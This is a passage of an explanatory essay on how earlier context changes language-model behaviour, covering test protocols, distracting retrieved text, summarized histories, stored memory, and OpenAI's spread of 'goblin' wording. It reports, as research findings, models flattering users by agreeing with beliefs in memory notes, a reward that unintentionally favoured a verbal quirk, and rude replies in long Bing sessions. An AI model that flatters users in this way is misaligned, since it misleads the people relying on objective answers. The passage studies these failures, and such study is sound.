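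If a model answers all the test questions in one session, the earlier text can shift many of its answers together, so the usual margin of error would be too small. The researcher would have to repeat the test in several sessions, with the questions in different orders, to see how much the total score varies.

Fresh contexts avoid these problems, but the resulting scores can overstate how well a model works in a long session. Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, asked six models the 198 science questions in GPQA-Diamond, alone and after up to 64,000 tokens of earlier conversation. The history consisted of either ordinary chats or exam questions from other subjects with their answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the longest length:

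| Model | No history | After chats | After exam questions, instructions only at the start | After exam questions, instructions repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 36.5 | 35.2 | 31.5 | 34.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 41.2 | 38.4 | 19.0 | 36.2 |
| Gemini Flash | 47.6 | 42.1 | 12.8 | 43.8 |
| Gemini Pro | 54.5 | 48.1 | 46.0 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 45.8 | 35.5 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.1 | 39.2 | 20.5 | 41.6 |

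Gemini Flash lost 73% of its correct answers when the instructions appeared only at the start. Its score of 12.8% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a cause other than wrong reasoning. Hankache and colleagues read the responses and found that the main cause was formatting. Models often chose the right option but wrote it in a form the scoring software couldn't read. Temkit cites the 73% as support for fresh contexts, but most of that drop comes from a failure to follow early instructions, not a shift in judgment.

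Repeating the instructions just before the question recovered most of the loss. The largest remaining drop at any length was 12% of the original score. Claude Sonnet fell far behind the smaller Claude Haiku when the instructions appeared only at the start, but regained a slight lead when they were repeated. So the way a test presents its instructions can change which model appears better.

These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may follow distant instructions more reliably. The test could also understate the problem. The researchers supplied the answers in the history, so the test leaves out the further drop that a model's own earlier mistakes can cause.

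### A testing protocol

These results suggest four steps for anyone who tests a model or uses one as a judge:

1. **Judge each item in a fresh context.** The other items then can't affect the verdict. Earlier scores for the same item should go too, since a judge may treat them as an anchor. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) points out that such scores can remain in the context as a tag on a revised draft. The cost is that the model has to process the instructions for every item.
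2. **Randomize the order.** If some items have to share a context, a new random order in each run prevents the same items from always coming after good or bad ones. It also prevents a sorted list from looking like drift. Each additional run costs as much as the first.
3. **Balance the batch if batching is unavoidable.** A similar number of likely approvals and rejections keeps one item from following ten rejections while another follows ten approvals. The tester needs some items with known verdicts to do this, and those items take up space in every batch.
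4. **Test long histories separately.** Anyone who plans to use the model in long sessions needs a second score from the same items after realistic histories. The 198 science questions take about 53,000 tokens alone but about 12.7 million with a 64,000-token history before each one.

The first step may cost less than it seems, because a system can reuse its stored calculations for a shared opening text. Suppose the instructions have 1,000 tokens, each of 25 items has 200, each verdict has 20, and stored tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. (These numbers are invented.)

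| Method | Tokens read | Cost with storage, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All items in one prompt | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| A fresh context for each item | 30,000 | 8,400 |
| One item per turn in one conversation | 96,000 | about 15,400 |

Using a fresh context for each item costs 40% more than a single prompt here, but a long conversation costs the most because the model processes the whole history again at every turn. Conversations are therefore a poor way to save money unless the items depend on each other.

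Randomizing and balancing can't fully replace fresh contexts. When Xie and Alanwar took the majority verdict from nine different orders of the same batch, 52% to 60% of the differences between random batches remained. Even the majority verdict from 15 new random batches differed from the verdict on the item judged alone in 8.4% to 17.8% of cases. Balanced histories also moved Temkit's judges by nearly 10 points, so balancing may shift all items by a similar amount without removing the shift. A tester who uses batches should also judge a sample of the items alone and report how often the two verdicts match.

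If only some items can have a fresh context, Xie and Alanwar recommend choosing the ambiguous ones. One way to find them is to judge every item twice, in different random batches, and then rejudge in a fresh context any item whose decision changes. This will miss some ambiguous items, because an item that passes in a share *p* of random batches gets different decisions in two batches with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half.

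In the long-history test, a tester can reduce computation by putting the same stored history before every question, but the result may then apply only to that history. Running the test with and without repeated instructions shows how much of a drop in score comes from forgotten instructions. Counting unreadable answers separately from wrong ones shows whether the model can no longer answer the questions or has only stopped following the required format.

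## Effects on deployed systems

A tester can give a model each item in a fresh context, but in everyday use an assistant's context usually contains search results, notes about the user, the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. Its developer may also have trained it on text that earlier versions wrote.

### Retrieved passages

Many assistants search a collection of documents before answering and add the best matches to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *ARMOR* (2026) classified the documents that a standard RAG system retrieved for questions requiring facts from several articles. Only 21.9% directly supported the answer, while 30.0% were related but unnecessary and 48.1% were irrelevant.

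In an early experiment, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that adding one irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems could cause language models to make errors (*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*). In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. After the researchers added that her neighbor buys shampoo and moisturizer every ten months, OpenAI's Codex model answered $96 with one style of prompt and $960 with another.

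The researchers chose 100 fairly easy problems and tested about 40 versions of each, adding different irrelevant sentences. When Codex reasoned step by step, its accuracy fell from 95.0% on the original problems to 72.4% on the altered ones. It solved only six of the 100 problems in every version. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem (63.1%) than when it was about something else, such as a person's shoe size (80.7%). Telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy to 77.8%, and taking the most common answer from 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%.

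Later models still have this problem. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that irrelevant text affected both the steps that models chose and the arithmetic within them. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models with three kinds of unhelpful text. These were a random document, a random chat history, and a text that another model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table shows some of the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

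| Test | No added text | Random document | Random chat | Text resembling the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, questions that combine several facts | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| SealQA, search questions | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.8 | 64.0 |
| AIME, contest mathematics | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Retail customer service with tools | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

Random documents did little harm on the first two tests, but a text resembling the question more than halved the score on MuSiQue. Real search results probably fall between these two conditions, because a search engine selects passages that resemble the question, but nobody wrote them to distract a model.

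Lee and colleagues report drops of up to 80% (for a small model with 8 billion parameters), but this figure depends heavily on how they averaged the scores. They used the harmonic mean, which gives the lowest scores the most weight. The model's score on the retail test fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which pulled down the whole average. With an ordinary average of the same 11 scores, the drop is about 45%.

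Agents that could search and calculate did better than the same models without tools when the context was clean, but worse when it contained unhelpful text. Lee and colleagues suggest that agents rely too heavily on tool results and carry errors from one step into the next.

Niu and colleagues measured a tendency for any word in the context to become more likely. This may contribute to these errors, but it can't explain all of them, since a model can also use an irrelevant fact in its reasoning without repeating the words.

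Accuracy can fall because a model declines to answer more questions, even if it gives no more false answers. *IRB* (2026) found that when the search missed the right documents, leading models often recognized that the retrieved text was irrelevant and declined to answer, so the user would know to look elsewhere. Reasoning models made fewer errors in this situation than other models did.

Retrieving more passages does not reliably improve answers. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found settings in which retrieving more passages was more likely to include the right one, but the answers got worse. An earlier paper reported that adding random documents improved answers. According to *The Powerless Noise* (2026), this benefit disappears in several modern models and came mostly from how the original experiment was set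 up.

### Limits on long sessions

In February 2023, Microsoft limited its new Bing chatbot to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. Most users found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Microsoft then raised the limits in steps. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reported the increase from 10 chats per session and 120 per day, and noted that long conversations had sometimes led to strange or rude replies. A limit on turns works whether the cause is the length of the history, the user's messages or the model's own earlier replies, so its success wouldn't show which of these was responsible.

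An agent with a task that takes thousands of steps can't start over after five. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, describes one that plays the video game Pokémon Blue, using software by the independent developer Joel Zhang. The software manages the agent's history in several ways:

- Every 100 turns, it replaces the list of recent actions with a summary.
- Every 1,000 turns, it compresses the existing summaries again.
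- Every 25 turns, a second copy of the model reads the same context, criticizes the agent's play and tries to point out false beliefs.
- It records each explored square of the map separately, with a count of visits.

The map is the most dependable of these records because ordinary software keeps it and no summary can distort it. The second copy of the model is a weaker safeguard because it reads the same context as the first, so a misleading summary can mislead both. The second copy is instructed to look for mistakes, which may help.

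### What cutting and summarizing lose

Deleting old turns removes earlier mistakes that can lead to new ones, but it also removes instructions, decisions and results. If a user tells a coding assistant at the start never to change a certain file, and the system later deletes that message, the assistant may change the file. It may also retry a repair that has already failed if the record of the failure has been deleted.

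A summary can preserve the rule, but the model writing it has to predict what later steps will need. It will usually keep the goal and the main events. It is more likely to drop an exact error message or the reason for rejecting an option, and either may matter later.

Repeated compression makes such losses add up. By turn 10,000, a detail from the start of the Pokémon game could have passed through one summary and ten further compressions. If it had a 90% chance of surviving each of them (an invented figure), its chance of surviving all 11 would be

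$$0.9^{11} \approx 0.31$$

Summaries can also make an error harder to correct. Suppose the coding assistant writes that a test is "probably" failing because a library is out of date, and a later result casts doubt on this. The full history contains both the "probably" and the later result, but a summary may contain only "The test fails because the library is out of date". The next model call then has no evidence against the statement, and the next summary will probably copy it.

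In the ledger task, a summary would likewise have preserved the wrong count. Developers can reduce the risk by storing exact instructions and values outside the conversation and reinserting them when the agent needs them. They can also require summaries to separate guesses from confirmed results, and keep the full log so the agent can check it.

Summaries may not be worth including for some tasks. In the tests of conversational inertia, replacing old rounds with summaries gave agents no clear advantage over deleting them. But the tested tasks were much shorter than a project lasting days, so the result may not apply to an agent that depends on early decisions.

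### Stored memory

Memory features carry text from one session into another. An assistant might save a note that a user is vegetarian and suggest suitable recipes weeks later. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that system prompts extracted from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suggest these products usually insert such notes at the start of each conversation. The notes can therefore affect answers to unrelated questions.

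Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models lists of 4 to 16 notes about invented users, followed by a question. They tested two kinds of failure. In cross-domain leakage, a note about one part of the user's life affects an answer about another. In memory-induced sycophancy, the model agrees with a belief in the notes when the question calls for an objective answer. They also asked questions that required the notes, to check that a model wasn't doing well just by ignoring them.

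The median failure rate was 53% for leakage, 97.8% for sycophancy and 16.5% for questions that required the notes. The leakage rate ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for the thinking version of a large Qwen3 model. Thinking had no consistent effect, since it was associated with more leakage in Qwen3 and less in Kimi-K2.

These aren't the failure rates that ordinary users would see. The researchers used an automated search to find notes and questions that made models fail, and they counted a failure if any one of three answers was bad. If each answer has the same probability *p* of being bad, the chance of at least one bad answer in three is

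$$1 - (1-p)^3$$

This gives 53% when *p* is about 22%. If some questions are much riskier than others, the rate for single answers is higher, up to 53%.

The control conditions are better evidence of the notes' effect. When the researchers swapped the notes at random between users, leakage fell to between a half and a twelfth of its former rate. Most of the leakage therefore came from the particular notes and not from the mere presence of personal information. Leakage was common when a note shared a phrase or a broad theme with the question. This is consistent with the mathematics problems, where sentences on the same topic were the most distracting. Switching memory off also reduced sycophancy substantially.

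Systems can try to filter out irrelevant notes before the model sees them. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a filter that measured how similar each note was to the question, and another in which a separate model chose the notes:

| Notes in the context | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure when notes were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 88% | about 20% |
| Those with a similarity of at least 60% | 0% | 14% | 97% |
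| Those that a separate model chose | 31% | almost unchanged | 27% |

The strict similarity filter prevented leakage by making the memory almost useless. The separate model kept more of the memory's benefit but did little to reduce sycophancy, perhaps because a user's belief about a subject looks relevant to a question about it. Telling models to ignore notes unless strictly necessary reduced failures but also suppressed helpful uses. A longer prompt, written by automated trial and error, struck a better balance. It told models to judge each note's relevance and never to treat the user's opinions as facts.

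People don't necessarily prefer answers that use memory, even in cases that weren't chosen to cause failure. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9%. They rated the rest about equal. When the instructions called for heavier personalization, they preferred the answer without memory in 49.3% of comparisons. With ordinary instructions, memory helped the GPT and Claude models but made Gemini's answers less popular.

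The notes can also be wrong. In a pilot test, *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) had models update their notes about a user over eight messages. The notes had places for direct observations, personality traits and predictions, and the instructions said to keep every entry unless a new message directly contradicted it. The paper acknowledges that the test therefore can't show that models would accumulate notes without that instruction. But a real product with such a rule would have the same weakness as a bad summary. A wrong guess about someone's personality could stay for months, since people seldom write a message that directly contradicts it.

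### OpenAI's goblins

A model's output can also influence later models if developers train on it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes how a verbal habit spread through several of the company's models. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The models mostly used these words in metaphors. OpenAI didn't find the rise especially alarming at first, but employees and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

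The main clue was that "goblin" appeared mostly in responses from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so its responses contained about 78 times as many mentions on average as the rest did.

OpenAI then examined the reinforcement learning that had trained this personality by comparing responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to be higher for responses with these words, though nobody had intended this.

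The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were in the context, but during training, mentions also rose without those instructions, by almost the same proportion. This spread differs from that in the experiments where a few new texts changed unrelated answers, because the model was learning from rewards for its own responses.

OpenAI's second explanation for the spread is reused text. Developers sometimes use responses from one round of training as examples for fine-tuning. If those responses contain an odd word, fine-tuning on them makes the model more likely to use it, and the model then writes more examples that contain it. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found odd mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

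A simple calculation shows how the reward and the reuse could work together. Suppose 1% of responses contain "goblin", and a response with the word is 1.5 times as likely to become a training example. If the next model matches its examples, the odds of a goblin increase by a factor of 1.5 in each round:

$$\text{odds}_n = 1.5^n \times \text{odds}_0$$

After four rounds, about 5% of responses would contain the word. Without the preference, the factor would be 1 and the rate would stay at 1% on average. In this invented example, reuse carries the habit into the next model, but the habit grows only with a preference for the word.

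The evidence for the reward's effect is stronger than the evidence for the effect of reused text. OpenAI directly measured the higher scores that the reward gave to outputs containing the words, and tracked how often the model used the words as training progressed. It also showed that the reused text contained the words, but it didn't report training the same model with and without those examples. Reused text could explain why GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality, used the words more than GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have contributed.

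OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored the words, and filtered training data containing names of creatures. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. When employees tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they immediately noticed its references to goblins, and the company added an instruction to the tool's prompt. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, is never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the request.

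### Instructions that name the unwanted word

The Codex instruction puts the names of six creatures into the context of every session. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) warned that mentioning a topic in a prompt makes a model more likely to bring it up, even when the prompt says not to. The title refers to how hard it is not to think of a pink elephant when told not to.

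Whether such an instruction backfires depends on what the model would have done without it. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, made this comparison in Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,500 questions with one-word answers. One asked for the capital of France, either with or without an instruction not to use the word "Paris". Rana first measured $P_0$, the probability of the word without the instruction, and then sampled 16 answers with it. The chance that the forbidden word still appeared was roughly

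$$\sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0)$$

where σ again gives a value between 0 and 1. The formula gives about 5% for a word the model would almost never have used and 45% for one it would always have used. For likely words, then, the instruction failed often but was still much better than no instruction.

The instruction raised the word's probability in about one question in six. This happened in 27.2% of the questions where the model's most likely answer broke the rule and in 12.8% of those where it didn't. Most failures therefore had another cause, usually that the instruction lowered the probability too little.

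The instruction backfired mostly on words that had been unlikely to begin with. $P_0$ was below 0.2 in 1,004 questions. The model broke the rule in 62 of them, and there the instruction had raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41. In the other 942, it had lowered the probability by an average of 0.02. Across all 1,004 questions, the probability rose by an average of about 0.007, so the instruction did no good overall for unlikely words.

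This result may not apply to an instruction about goblins. Rana chose questions whose expected answer was the forbidden word, so the instruction also revealed the answer to a model that might not have found it otherwise. An instruction about goblins doesn't help a model with a programming task in this way. The experiment also covered only one fairly small model and one-word answers.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested nine open models with prompts such as "Do not mention" followed by a word, and then up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They report that the word was more likely soon after the instruction in most of the models, though hardly or not at all in GPT-OSS-20B. However, their main measure compares this with the word's probability after the same instruction and a long stretch of text. A word's probability could fall with distance after any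 mention of it, so the drop they found doesn't show that the models would have used the word less without the instruction.

Telling a model to suppress a concept seems to have a weaker effect inside the model than simply mentioning it, but the concept still leaves a trace. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measured how easily a concept could be detected in models' internal numbers. Detection was easiest when the prompt simply mentioned the concept, somewhat harder when the prompt told the model to suppress it, and much harder when the concept was absent. A detectable concept does not necessarily appear in the model's answer.

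Rana suggests naming a category instead, such as "Do not mention any cities", but didn't test whether this works better. The Codex instruction would suit such a test because OpenAI published a command that removes the lines about goblins. OpenAI's account doesn't include how often the words appeared with and without those lines. A tester could run the same programming tasks with the original instruction, with no instruction, and with an instruction only to use plain language without metaphors. The tester would need to count each creature separately, because the original instruction could reduce mentions of goblins, which GPT-5.5 already overused, while increasing mentions of pigeons.
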